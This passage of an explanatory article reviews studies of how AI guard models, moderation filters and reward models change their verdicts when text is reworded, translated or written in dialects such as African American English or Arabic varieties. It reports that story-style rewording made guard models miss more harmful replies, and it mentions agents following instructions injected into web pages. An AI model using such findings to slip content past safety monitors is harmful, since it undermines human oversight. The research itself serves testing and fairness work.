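Llama Guard 3 8B performed fairly well. When the replies were rewritten as stories, its false-positive rate rose from 12% to 18% and its recall rose from 96% to 98%. ShieldGemma 9B did worse, missing 50% of the harmful replies in their original form and 70% as stories. With 50 harmful and 50 harmless replies, the changes in error rates mean that at least 4 verdicts changed for Llama Guard and at least 13 for ShieldGemma. Bulleted lists slightly improved the accuracy of all four models that Eiras and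 colleagues tested. The sample is small, and turning a reply into a story changes it more than a paraphrase does, but the test confirms that style alone can affect a guard model's errors.

### Training for consistency

Pinneri and Louizos propose a remedy that requires no human labels. For each set of rewordings, they calculate a target score t from the guard model's own scores p₁, …, pₙ. They then train the model to reduce the average distance from the target:

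loss = (|p₁ − t| + … + |pₙ − t|) / n.

The loss is zero when every wording gets the target score. Training changes only a small number of added weights, so it can run on a single graphics processor.

The choice of target score matters a great deal. In an invented example, a model gives five wordings of one harmful reply safety scores of 0.20, 0.25, 0.40, 0.85 and 0.95. The first three fall below the threshold, so the model correctly classifies those wordings as unsafe. Training towards the mean of 0.53 would push all five scores just over the threshold, and the model would then wrongly classify every wording as safe.

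In the experiment, training towards the mean often produced the lowest set flip rates, but it did so by raising safety scores generally. This lowers flip rates because a model that rates every reply safe never changes its classification. Some models no longer had any replies in the confidently unsafe bin. On BeaverTails, which has human safety labels, training towards the mean reduced accuracy by an average of 0.7% for the larger models and 1.3% for the smaller ones, and training towards the median reduced it by similar amounts.

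The researchers' own target takes account of skew, the tendency of scores to have a longer tail on one side. It involves three steps:

1. They convert each score p to its log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out scores near 0 and 1.
2. They calculate Bowley's skewness, (Q₃ + Q₁ − 2Q₂) / (Q₃ − Q₁), where Q₁, Q₂ and Q₃ are the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the log-odds. The result is positive if a few wordings score much higher than the rest.
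3. They choose the target accordingly, for example the 25th percentile if the skew is positive, the 75th if it is negative and the 40th if the scores are roughly symmetric.

In the example, the log-odds are −1.39, −1.10, −0.41, 1.73 and 2.94, and the skewness is 0.51. The target is therefore the 25th percentile, a score of 0.25, and the loss is 0.30. Training now pulls the two high scores down.

This works because most of the model's scores were right before training. If a harmful reply scored high in most wordings and low in a few, the target would be the 75th percentile, and the model would learn to pass all of them. After training, Llama Guard 3 8B scored "Don't let anyone in" at 0.12 and "Prevent any unauthorized access" at 0.44. It now labels both unsafe, which is consistent but may be wrong if the sentences are about a locked door.

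Across the six models, the average of the three bins fell from 36.1% to 14.9%. Accuracy on BeaverTails rose by 1.6 percentage points, or about 2.5% in relative terms. It improved for five models and fell slightly for the smaller Granite Guardian, so the training did more than push the models towards one label. Some published averages don't match the bins. For Llama Guard 3 8B, the stated average after training is 24.7%, but the mean of its three published rates is 27.8%.

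The results are less favourable when split by whether the original scored as safe or unsafe. The set flip rate fell for all six models on originals that scored as unsafe, in one case from 79.5% to 36.8%, but rose for five of them on originals that scored as safe. For Llama Guard 3 8B, the rate on safe originals rose from 0.54% to 1.59%, which matters if safe replies are much more common than unsafe ones. If 5% of originals scored as unsafe both before and after training, the share of all replies with a changed verdict would rise from 3.5% to 4.0%.

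Pinneri and Louizos also tried styles absent from training, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. Again, set flip rates fell for all six models among confidently unsafe replies, but rose for three among confidently safe ones. The method makes the models less likely to pass a reworded version of a reply they have blocked, but it may also make them block more rewordings of harmless replies.

### Translated requests to AI agents

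Demirkiran and Ernstberger, of the security company Kontext, studied guard models used for a different task, checking the actions of AI agents. An agent uses tools to carry out a user's request, for instance by reading emails or making a payment. Before each step, a guard model reads the request, the history so far and the proposed action, and decides whether to block that action. An action may be unsafe because the agent has followed instructions that an attacker hid in a web page or email.

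Demirkiran and Ernstberger's benchmark, LinguaGuardBench, uses 1,220 steps that other researchers had labelled, 868 safe and 352 unsafe. The steps come from 589 agent runs but only 58 different user requests. Demirkiran and Ernstberger translated the requests into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic, and left everything else in English. Because the proposed action and its label stayed the same, translating the request should not have changed the guard model's verdict.

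Gemini 3.8 Flash translated the requests, and two other language models checked that the task was still the same. People read all the German, French and Turkish requests. Nobody on the team reads Swahili or Amharic, so for those languages the team relied on the models and on translations back into English. The team fixed four Amharic requests, including one in which "both lunch and dinner" had become "lunch or dinner".

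A verdict can also change for reasons unrelated to language. At a temperature of zero, a language model should always choose its most probable next token and so give the same answer every time, but small rounding differences and the way a server groups requests can change the answer. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports flip rates of 2.8% and 7.9% for two OpenAI models that judged the same material repeatedly at this setting. In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its votes on which reply was safer when the researchers repeated the run, although the overall results moved by at most one percentage point.

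Demirkiran and Ernstberger controlled for this noise in two ways. They ran each commercially hosted model three times on every step. They also created a whitespace placebo, a version of each request with a space added at the end and any double spaces reduced to single ones. The flip rate under the placebo shows how often verdicts change when the wording doesn't. Subtracting it gives the placebo-adjusted flip rate:

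adjusted flip rate = flip rate under translation − flip rate under the placebo.

TS-Guard, a model built to check agents' actions, changed 9.3% of its verdicts when the requests were in Turkish and 4.5% under the placebo, for an adjusted rate of 4.8 percentage points. This rate is an average and doesn't show which verdicts changed because of the translation. It also slightly understates translation's effect if noise sometimes reverses a change that translation caused. If noise and translation act independently, translation alone would change about 5.3% of TS-Guard's verdicts.

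The placebo makes the biggest difference for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The placebo alone changed 12.7% of its verdicts, while English rewordings changed between 12.4% and 14.9%, more than for any other guard model. Wording therefore accounted for almost none of this instability.

### Effects by language and model

The next table shows average placebo-adjusted flip rates in percentage points. The first two rows cover models with 4 to 12 billion parameters.

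| Guard models | French | German | Turkish | Swahili | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small general models | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Four purpose-built agent guards | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| Four larger open models | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Three frontier models | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

For Swahili and Amharic, the third row covers only two models and the fourth only Gemini 3.8 Flash. In the first two rows, the effect was generally larger for languages with less text available for training. The largest single effect was on ShieldAgent, a purpose-built guard, which changed 12.1% of its verdicts in Swahili, compared with 1.6% under the placebo.

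Amharic was the only language in the test with a non-Latin script, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the script from that of scarce training data. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a multilingual guard model, describes a shortcut in which a non-Latin script alone raises the unsafe score. This could explain why several models blocked more safe steps in Amharic, but not why Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B missed more attacks in Amharic than in any other language.

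The kind of error varied with model size. No model with at least 12 billion parameters lost a statistically significant amount of recall, but several blocked more safe steps. Nemotron 3.5, which has 30 billion parameters, wrongly blocked 33.8% of safe steps in English and 38.8% in Amharic, a difference of about 43 steps. Only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters lost a significant amount of recall. Nemotron Nano 9B caught 54.0% of unsafe steps in English and 46.6% in Amharic, so it missed about 26 more in Amharic.

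Size may not be the cause of this pattern. Several of the larger models caught every unsafe step in English but also blocked about a third of the safe ones. They blocked so readily that a moderate shift toward allowing steps might not make them miss an attack. Demirkiran and Ernstberger also found exceptions among the smaller models, such as TS-Guard, which blocked more safe steps in German, Turkish and Amharic. ShieldAgent's verdicts were the least stable under translation, yet its false-positive rate fell in every language from a high starting point of 43.8%.

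A few requests caused many of the changed verdicts. TS-Guard blocked 12% of the 26 steps for one request about hotels in Paris, and 92% when the request was in Turkish. That request accounts for about 21 of the roughly 113 verdicts that TS-Guard changed in Turkish. The published uncertainty ranges treat the 589 agent runs as independent, although there are only 58 requests and many runs share the same one. Demirkiran and Ernstberger acknowledge that these ranges are probably too narrow, and some of the effects they call significant might disappear with a larger set of requests.

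They also reworded the requests in English in six ways: typing errors, different vocabulary, a terse style, a polite and wordy style, a casual style, and a version written by a person. Averaged over all six, the adjusted flip rate was at most 1.4 percentage points for any general model and 3.5 points for ShieldAgent, compared with 7.7 points for ShieldAgent under translation.

Some individual effects were larger than these averages. The polite and wordy style lowered the false-positive rate of one small Nemotron model by 4.8 percentage points and raised that of Qwen 3.5 9B by 3.0. The human rewordings changed ShieldAgent's verdicts by 5.5 points more than the placebo did, more than the 4.7 points for French. A guard's score in this test could be 0, 0.5 or 1, and the main results count 0.5 or above as a reason to block. Raising that threshold to 1 increased the average effect of English rewording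 on the small Nemotron model from 1.4 to 2.7 points.

Gemini 3.8 Flash was the most accurate guard model, and its verdicts did not change in any language. To find out why, Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed the user's request. Gemini gave the same verdict in all 3,660 comparisons, so on this benchmark it could decide from the history and the proposed action alone. Changes to the request therefore don't affect its verdicts here, but this doesn't show that Gemini would be equally consistent if its verdicts depended on the request.

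Part of the translation effect may come from mixing languages. In about 60% of steps, the history largely restated the request in English. Claude Sonnet 5, TS-Guard and some others changed more verdicts on these steps, perhaps because the English restatement no longer seemed to match the translated request. The larger open models that blocked more safe steps generally changed fewer verdicts on them, perhaps because a foreign-language request looked suspicious when nothing else explained it. Demirkiran and Ernstberger had predicted only the second pattern, and they proposed both explanations after seeing the results. An agent that received a request in Turkish might also write its notes in Turkish, which could make the effect larger or smaller.

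### How far the results can be reconciled

The choice of measure could account for much of the gap. Suppose that each reply has 15 rewordings, and that 3.7% of replies have at least one rewording that changes the verdict. If only one rewording of each affected reply changes the verdict, the flip rate across all pairs is 3.7% / 15, or about 0.25%. If all 15 do, it is 3.7%. Both figures are far below 44.5%.

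The set flip rate also depends on the mix of safe and unsafe texts. In LinguaGuardBench, 29% of steps are unsafe. If 29% of replies scored as unsafe and the flip rates on either side of the threshold stayed the same, Llama Guard 3 8B's overall set flip rate would be about 17.5%. With 15 rewordings per set, the flip rate across pairs could then be from 1.2% to 17.5%. A rate near 1.2% would be consistent with the small effects in LinguaGuardBench, but a rate near 17.5% would clearly conflict with them. Narrowing this range would require the number of changed verdicts within each set.

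The tasks also differ, because Pinneri and Louizos reworded the text that the guard model had to judge, whereas Demirkiran and Ernstberger changed only the context for judging an action. Rewording the judged text could have a larger effect, especially on models that barely need the context. *MrGuard* (2025) tested translations of the judged text and found that guard models did not always give a prompt the same label in English and in another language. The rate of agreement varied between models. *Benchmarking LLM Guardrails in Handling Multilingual Toxicity* (2024) found that guard models also classified text less accurately in languages with fewer resources.

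The two experiments had no guard models in common. All six in the first were small, purpose-built safety classifiers from 2024. In the second, English rewording barely affected the small general models but affected two of the four purpose-built guards more strongly, so small size alone doesn't explain the first result. Specialised training might explain it, perhaps because it teaches a model to rely on the wording of its examples. However, neither experiment compared a model before and after such training.

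Another difference is how the researchers obtained the verdicts. Pinneri and Louizos used the probability behind a label, whereas most models in LinguaGuardBench wrote out a structured answer. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven language models with 12 versions of the instructions and found that much of their apparent sensitivity came from the scoring method, including the use of probabilities. That explanation is less reassuring for a guard model, because a filter that uses the probability will block or pass texts accordingly. (Reworded replies can also change the scores of reward models, where the score is the whole output.)

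Pinneri and Louizos did not report repeated runs or a placebo edit, such as an extra space. They read a probability directly, which avoids the randomness of generated text, so noise probably explains little of their result outside the ambiguous bin. But their guard models might react to a placebo edit, and some of the apparent sensitivity to wording would then be sensitivity to any change at all. Faulty rewordings are a likelier source of error, because a small model wrote and checked them. LinguaGuardBench used larger models and human readers.

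A direct test would use the same guard models for both tasks and reword the judged text and the context separately. It would include a whitespace placebo, have people check that the rewording kept the meaning, and report flip rates for pairs as well as sets. To reduce the language effect, Demirkiran and Ernstberger suggest translating requests into English before they reach the guard model, or setting a different threshold for each language, but they tried neither. Pinneri and Louizos trained their models only on English rewordings, so it is also unknown whether consistency training would work across languages.

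## Dialect and moderation filters

A user can reword a harmless message that a filter flags and try again, but someone who writes in a dialect the filter handles badly faces the problem with every message. Even a modest gap in error rates therefore affects the same people repeatedly. Researchers first measured such gaps on Twitter, mostly for African American English (AAE), a variety of English common among African Americans, although not all of them use it and some other people do.

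### Tweets and the people who labelled them

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two collections of tweets often used to train hate speech classifiers. Crowdworkers had labelled about 25,000 tweets in the first as hate speech, offensive or neither, and about 100,000 in the second as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. Twitter doesn't record dialect, so the researchers estimated it from each tweet's words, using a model built from 60 million geolocated tweets and US census data on race.

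The more strongly a tweet's words pointed to AAE, the more likely it was to be labeled "offensive" in the first collection (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the second (0.35). The "hate speech" label in the first collection had almost no correlation with dialect.

Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection and tested it on tweets left out of its training. In the table, "wrongly toxic" is the share of tweets not labeled "offensive" (first collection) or "abusive" (second) that the classifier gave that label. "Wrongly none" is the share of tweets not labeled harmless that the classifier put in the harmless category. Mainstream American English is what the researchers call White-aligned English.

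| Collection | Dialect | Accuracy | Wrongly toxic | Wrongly none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | AAE | 94.3% | 46.3% | 1.1% |
| First | Mainstream | 87.5% | 9.0% | 7.9% |
| Second | AAE | 81.4% | 26.0% | 4.2% |
| Second | Mainstream | 82.7% | 4.5% | 30.5% |

The first classifier was more accurate on AAE than on mainstream English, yet it was five times as likely to label a non-offensive tweet offensive if the tweet was in AAE. The make-up of the dataset probably explains this. The tweets came from a Twitter search for terms in a hate speech database, and 77% of them were labeled "offensive". A classifier that applies this label often will usually be right on such tweets, and its errors will be on the few that are non-offensive.

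Accuracy can hide a gap between two dialects even when the same share of texts in each is harmful. In this invented example, a filter judges 1,000 texts in each dialect.

| | Mainstream | AAE |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless texts | 800 | 800 |
| Harmless texts blocked | 40 (5%) | 120 (15%) |
| Harmful texts | 200 | 200 |
| Harmful texts passed | 100 (50%) | 20 (10%) |
| Correct verdicts | 860 (86%) | 860 (86%) |

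The filter is right 86% of the time for both groups, but its false-positive rate is three times as high for African American English (AAE). Accuracy is equal because the filter blocks 80 more harmless texts in AAE but also catches 80 more harmful ones.

The crowdworkers' labels may be part of the problem. To test this, Sap and colleagues collected new ratings of 1,351 tweets, five per tweet in each of three versions of the task. One group of workers saw only the tweet, another also saw its estimated dialect, and a third was told to consider the author's likely race. Workers who saw only the tweet judged that an AAE tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of ratings. The share fell to 33.1% among workers who saw the dialect and to 30.1% among those told to consider race. Workers were also less likely to find the tweets offensive themselves, but only the drop in the race version, from 26.9% to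 18.0%, was statistically significant.

About three quarters of the workers were White, and some may have softened their ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment also can't show which ratings were right, because a worker who knows the dialect might recognise a harmless idiom or might excuse a real insult.

### Perspective and other commercial services

Sap and colleagues also tried a few phrases on Perspective, the toxicity-scoring service run by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6% for toxicity. "I saw his ass yesterday", which AAE speakers understand as equally harmless, scored 95%. These examples show that one word can greatly change the score, but a handful of chosen phrases can't show how often this happens to real users.

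Perspective handled 500 million requests a day in 2021, and *The New York Times* was among its users. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will close after 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not help customers move to a replacement. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool. Once the service closes, nobody will be able to repeat the old audits or check whether the gaps had narrowed, and each site will have to find out how its new filter handles dialect.

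*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest audit of Perspective and its competitors. The audit dates from 2024 and used about five million queries to test five commercial services. The table shows results for two of the four datasets, HateXplain and ToxiGen. HateXplain contains social media posts. ToxiGen contains statements, many of them written by a language model, and much of the hate in them is implicit.

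| Service | HateXplain: harmless flagged | HateXplain: hate missed | ToxiGen: harmless flagged | ToxiGen: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 41.1% | 8.9% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Amazon | 44.2% | 20.0% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Perspective | 42.3% | 20.6% | 1.2% | 75.4% |
| Microsoft | 61.2% | 10.3% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| Google Cloud | 76.8% | 4.0% | 39.1% | 35.5% |

OpenAI's 33.2% figure is doubtful. Half of the texts were hateful, so its stated accuracy of 70.3% would mean it missed about 54% of the hateful ones.

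Every service flagged far more harmless texts in HateXplain than in ToxiGen. Hartmann and colleagues trace many of these errors to words for groups of people. Google's service, for example, labelled 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people toxic, when only 200 were. In a separate test, they replaced the name of a majority group with that of a minority without changing the rest of the sentence. Sentences with "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than their counterparts. OpenAI's service was the least sensitive to such swaps.

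These results concern the people a text is about, who may not have written it. The only evidence on dialect comes from a sample of 928 false positives that two of the researchers sorted by apparent cause. They attributed 1% of Google's errors to dialect and between 5% and 7% of the other services' errors. These small percentages are weak evidence about the risk to speakers, which also depends on what share of the harmless texts was in dialect. Texts in dialect that made up 7% of the false positives would have a false-positive rate seven times the overall rate if they were 1% of the harmless texts, but a below-average rate if they were 10%.

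### Natural texts or paired rewrites

An audit of natural texts, such as the one by Sap and colleagues, measures errors on things people actually wrote. Its weakness is that dialect comes mixed with topic and tone. Suppose that a filter blocks 30% of harmless tweets that contain a swear word and 2% of other harmless tweets, whatever the dialect. If 40% of the harmless AAE tweets in a sample contain swearing and 10% of the mainstream ones do, the false-positive rates will be

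- AAE: 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 2% = 13.2%
- mainstream: 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 2% = 4.8%.

In this example, the rates differ almost threefold even though the filter does not react to dialect at all. The burden on AAE speakers is real, but the remedy would be to change how the filter handles swearing. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the average tweet is equally toxic in both dialects, and that checking this would require a deep understanding of each community's norms.

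Natural audits also depend on the kind of labels that the crowdworker experiment put in doubt. If raters mark harmless AAE tweets as offensive, blocking those tweets counts as correct, and the measured false-positive rate can be lower than the true one.

A paired audit keeps the topic fixed and can give both versions the same label, but its results depend on the quality of the rewrites. A language model asked for African American English may produce a caricature, add slang or change the tone, and the filter may react to those changes instead of the dialect. The best pairs would come from people who speak both varieties, but these are slow and expensive to collect. Paired texts are better for testing whether the wording causes a filter to block a text, while natural texts are better for measuring how often a group's harmless texts get blocked.

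### Filters in front of image generators

In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) audited filters that check requests to image generators. They started with 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts in mainstream American English. GPT-5.4 rewrote each one in five dialects, which gave 23,080 pairs. Three filters classified the text of every prompt: NSFW-T, a small open classifier; LatentGuard, which compares a prompt with a list of harmful concepts; and OpenAI's moderation API.

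| Version of the prompts | NSFW-T: false-positive rate | NSFW-T: recall | LatentGuard: false-positive rate | LatentGuard: recall | OpenAI: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream American | 15.6% | 71.6% | 3.8% | 37.3% | 30.0% |
| African American | 32.4% | 88.1% | 8.1% | 52.4% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 76.1% | 2.8% | 45.2% | 28.2% |
| Colloquial Singaporean | 21.3% | 74.1% | 8.6% | 41.9% | 28.5% |
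| Indian | 15.7% | 69.4% | 1.3% | 34.6% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 73.2% | 6.5% | 41.7% | 25.4% |

Rewriting prompts in AAE doubled NSFW-T's false-positive rate, while OpenAI's API flagged almost no harmless prompts in any dialect but missed more of the harmful ones. LatentGuard caught more harmful prompts when they were written in dialect. Kim and colleagues say it "over-flags" these prompts, but flagging a harmful prompt is correct, so the only fault is that LatentGuard misses more harmful prompts in mainstream English.

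NSFW-T's results for AAE closely resemble the invented example above. The published rates imply that it classified 78.3% of the mainstream prompts and 77.5% of the AAE prompts correctly, so a benchmark that reported only accuracy would have shown almost no difference between them.

OpenAI's low recall partly reflects a disagreement over what counts as harmful. More than a third of the prompts labeled harmful are requests for logos, cartoon characters, political figures or political metaphors, which a general moderation service may have no reason to block.

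To check whether the filters were reacting to any unusual text, Kim and colleagues added random typing errors to the mainstream prompts until a language model's numerical representation of each prompt had moved as far as it did for the dialect version. Typing errors changed NSFW-T's false-positive rate by less than half a percentage point, so the dialect wording must account for nearly all of its increase. The evidence of dialect bias is weaker for OpenAI's API, because its recall fell by 4.6 points for Jamaican English but typing errors alone lowered it by 2.8. Sensitivity to unusual text also explains most of LatentGuard's extra false positives in AAE.

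The quality of the rewrites is harder to judge, because no speakers of the dialects wrote or checked them. Kim and colleagues had a second language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, turn the rewrites back into mainstream English, and 98.5% of the results matched the original content, according to an automated judge. But a capable model may restore a meaning that the rewrite had blurred. The published examples also contain small additions. In a harmless skateboarding prompt, "dynamic jump trick" became "a sick jump trick and stuff", and the prompt's score rose from 0.05 to 0.92.

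The largest effect, for Chicano English, is also the most doubtful, because the rewrites may have changed what the prompts meant. For harmless prompts, the average similarity between a rewrite and its original was 0.61, against 0.56 for two unrelated prompts on the same kind of subject. Images generated from the two versions were much more alike than images from unrelated prompts, which suggests that the content survived. But each pair of images also shared a random starting point, which would make them look more alike whatever the prompt. The rewrites behind the rise for African American English (AAE) were somewhat closer to their originals, with a similarity of 0.69.

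Kim and colleagues also tested PromptGuard, which steers an image generator by adding a learned safety instruction to the prompt. They counted a harmless prompt as over-censored if PromptGuard made the image match the request much less closely. This happened for 20% of mainstream prompts and for between 40% and 50% of prompts in each dialect, including Indian English, which NSFW-T had handled normally. Some of these cases may be worse images rather than censorship, since both lower the match. Safe Latent Diffusion, which intervenes while the image is forming, stayed below 1% in every version.

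### Retraining with more dialect

To look for a cause, Kim and colleagues trained new filters from DistilBERT, the small language model that NSFW-T is built on. The training sets each had about 4,150 prompts and differed only in the share written in dialect. The gap below is the difference in false-positive rate between a dialect and mainstream English, averaged over ten training runs.

| Training prompts in dialect | Method | Accuracy on worst group | Gap in percentage points |
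|---|---|---|---|
| None | ordinary | 68.2% | 11.5 |
| 0.5% | ordinary | 84.6% | 5.2 |
| 0.5% | group-balanced | 90.8% | 3.0 |
| 1% | ordinary | 99.5% | 0.1 |
| Five sixths | ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0 |

Group-balanced training draws equally from 12 groups, one for each combination of language variety and label, without changing the training set, so the few dialect prompts come up much more often. A more elaborate method, which also focuses on whichever group has the highest error, reduced the gap only to 2.9 points.

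Kim and colleagues recommend group-balanced training when dialect data is scarce, but their evidence is weak. Standard deviations between runs were about six points, so the difference between 5.2 and 3.0 could easily be chance. Adding dialect prompts had a much clearer effect. Going from none to 1%, or about 42 prompts, almost eliminated the gap.

Real filters may be harder to repair. GPT-5.4 wrote the dialect prompts for both training and testing, so the new filters may have learned its version of each dialect. The harmless prompts all came from photo captions and the harmful ones from another collection, which probably made them easy to tell apart. The experiment shows that a lack of dialect data can cause a gap. But the new filters' recall was the same in every dialect, while NSFW-T's rose by 16 points in AAE, so NSFW-T's gap may have other causes too.

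### Guard models and Arabic dialects

Kim and colleagues also tested OpenAI's API on German and Arabic. Its recall fell from 31.9% in standard German to 24.1% in Bavarian, and from 27.7% in Modern Standard Arabic to 25.2% in Egyptian Arabic. Arabic speakers use Modern Standard Arabic mainly for formal writing and regional dialects in everyday life, so a filter tested only on the standard form may miss much of what users type.

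For *SalamahBench* (2026), Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues collected 8,270 harmful prompts in Modern Standard Arabic and had a language model translate them into Egyptian, Syrian, Saudi, Lebanese and Moroccan Arabic. They gave all the versions to chatbots and used three guard models to classify the replies as safe or unsafe. According to Qwen3Guard in strict mode, the average share of unsafe replies across harm categories was 3.9 percentage points higher in dialect than in Modern Standard Arabic for the chatbot Karnak and 1.5 points higher for Fanar. For a third chatbot, ALLaM, it was 0.8 points lower, which could be chance.

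The answer depends heavily on the guard model. The first two columns of numbers below show the share of replies each guard model judged unsafe when the prompts went to Qwen 3.8, a general multilingual chatbot. The last column shows how often each guard model agreed with human labels on 1,440 replies from the three Arabic chatbots.

| Guard model | Unsafe, standard Arabic | Unsafe, Moroccan | Agreement with people |
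|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (strict) | 1.4% | 3.6% | 84.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.3% | 3.0% | 65.3% |
| PolyGuard | 1.0% | 0.5% | 59.0% |
| Majority of the three | 0.4% | 0.9% | 67.8% |

On the same replies, Llama Guard flagged ten times as many as unsafe when the prompt was in Moroccan Arabic, while PolyGuard flagged half as many. PolyGuard's result is weak evidence, because it caught only 6.7% of the replies that people had labelled unsafe. A majority vote did worse than the best guard model alone, because two weak models could outvote it. The human-labelled sample deliberately included many replies that at least one guard model had flagged, so agreement rates would differ in ordinary use.

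SalamahBench provides less evidence about how guard models read dialect than its design might suggest. All but 22 of the 1,440 replies that people labelled were in Modern Standard Arabic, because the chatbots usually answered in the standard form whichever form the user wrote in. The agreement rates therefore measure how guard models judge standard Arabic. All the prompts were harmful, so the benchmark also can't show whether guard models block harmless requests more often when they are in dialect. Native speakers checked a sample of 120 translations, all into Egyptian Arabic.

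### Whether a filter should err towards blocking

A developer might accept the false positives on the grounds that missing a harmful text is worse than blocking a harmless one. This is often true, and it can be put precisely. Let p be the probability that a text is harmful, and let a miss cost k times as much as a false positive. Passing the text has an expected cost of k × p, and blocking it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Blocking is therefore the better choice when

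p > 1 / (1 + k).

If missing a harmful text is nine times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the filter should block anything with more than a 10% chance of being harmful. This rule can justify some gaps between groups in how often the filter blocks harmless texts. If one group's harmless texts more often concern weapons or drugs, any filter will give more of them high risk scores, and a single strict threshold will block more of them.

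Two prompts that ask for the same picture in different dialects should get the same verdict from a filter. NSFW-T scored one harmless description of an unmade bed and a laptop at 0.07 in mainstream English and 0.69 in African American English (AAE). With a threshold of 0.5, or a stricter one of 0.1, a filter would pass the mainstream English version and block the AAE version.

NSFW-T caught about 365 more harmful prompts in AAE than in mainstream English, but it also blocked about 403 more harmless ones. That ratio depends on the test set, in which nearly half the prompts were harmful. If only 1% of real requests were harmful, the same rates would mean about 100 extra harmless requests blocked for each extra harmful one caught. A developer who accepts that tradeoff for AAE should be willing to accept it for mainstream English too, by lowering the threshold there. For Chicano English, the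 tradeoff is poor even on the test prompts, with almost seven extra harmless prompts blocked for each extra harmful one caught.

A preference for blocking too much over blocking too little does not justify a filter that misses more harm in dialect, as OpenAI's API did. Anyone who considers missed harm worse than wrongful blocking should find this gap more serious than extra wrongful blocking of dialect.

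The best justification for a filter treating dialects differently is that it may be less certain about a dialect that was rare in its training data. While that uncertainty lasts, blocking more of the unclear cases can be reasonable if a miss could be catastrophic, as in a filter for requests about biological weapons. The difference is much harder to defend in a filter for nudity or rude language, especially if a few dozen well-chosen training examples would remove most of the uncertainty.

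## Reward models scoring African American English

A reward model scores a chatbot's reply together with the user's prompt, so dialect in either can affect the score. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested both effects on 17 reward models with about 2 to 20 billion parameters. Twelve were ordinary reward models. The other five were chatbots trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a chatbot to human preferences without a separate reward model. Their score for a reply reflects how much more probable DPO made that reply.

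### A benchmark translated by rule

The main test material came from RewardBench, a benchmark in which each item has a prompt, a "chosen" reply and a "rejected" reply. For some items, people judged which reply was better. For others, a stronger language model wrote the chosen reply and a weaker one wrote the rejected reply. Mire and colleagues removed items containing computer code, because translation would break the code, and kept 1,843. They then translated every prompt and reply from mainstream American English into AAE in two steps:

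1. Ten rules from *VALUE* (2022), a translation tool, changed the grammar, for example by dropping "is" or replacing "isn't" with "ain't". Three AAE speakers had checked the rules on more than 2,500 sentence pairs. By majority vote, the changes made by each rule were acceptable at least 91.4% of the time.
2. Ten rules from a second tool, PhonATe, changed the spelling to suggest pronunciation, for example "deh" for "the". Linguistics students who speak AAE had rated its translations of social media posts at 4.69 out of 5 for preserving the meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness.

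Errors can build up in a long reply. If each change independently had a 91.4% chance of being acceptable, a reply with ten changes would have only a 41% chance of all ten being acceptable. Clear mistakes in the published examples include "other tops of financial crimes" for "other types of financial crimes", and "manned" for "manage" in advice on managing negative feelings.

Mire and colleagues also used 2,365 pairs of texts written by people. Most were AAE tweets paired with rewrites in mainstream English. The other 346 pairs came from *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023) and included transcribed speech. The texts had no prompts or chosen and rejected replies, so the researchers left the prompt empty and compared only the scores of the two versions.

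### Less accurate in translated AAE

A reward model gets an item right if it scores the chosen reply above the rejected one. All 17 models were less accurate when the whole item was in translated AAE. The drop ranged from 1 to 7 percentage points and averaged about 4. It was statistically significant for 12 models.

A drop of 4 points is a net loss of about 74 items out of 1,843. Many more verdicts may have changed, in both directions, but Mire and colleagues do not report the flip rate.

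One of the prompts is a request for a partner's iPhone PIN. The chosen reply is a refusal because a PIN is private, and the rejected reply is "1234". Matter-0.1, a DPO model, scored the refusal higher in mainstream English. In the AAE version, where the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it scored "1234" higher. The PIN is presumably a guess, but a change of dialect alone should not lead a reward model to score a guess above a refusal.

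The translation changed several words in the refusal, including "the owner" to "deh owner", but had nothing to change in the other reply, "1234". A model that penalized any strange spelling would therefore have lowered only the refusal's score. In three of the eight published examples, including this one, the rejected reply shows no sign of translation. This imbalance could explain some of the lost accuracy. Comparing items in which both replies had about the same number of changes would show how much.

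Some reversals made a reward model stricter. When a user asked how to "kill the lights" in a room, another model preferred the helpful answer in mainstream English but a refusal in AAE. The 4-point drop is not a measure of lost safety, because RewardBench covers much more than safety, and one published example is a division problem. Matter-0.1 itself lost only about 1 point overall, which was not significant.

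### Scores for the same text in two dialects

Mire and colleagues also tested whether the models generally score AAE lower, whether or not that changes which reply ranks higher. They used a paired test to check whether the average difference in score between the two versions of each text was further from zero than chance would explain. With thousands of pairs, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant.

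Cohen's d measures the size of the difference by dividing the average difference by a standard deviation, a measure of spread. For paired data, this is usually the standard deviation of the differences. If the mainstream versions score 0.3 higher on average and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.6, d is 0.5. If the differences also follow a bell curve, the mainstream version scores higher in about 69% of pairs, compared with 54% when d is 0.1. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Because d has no units, it can be compared across reward models that use different scales.

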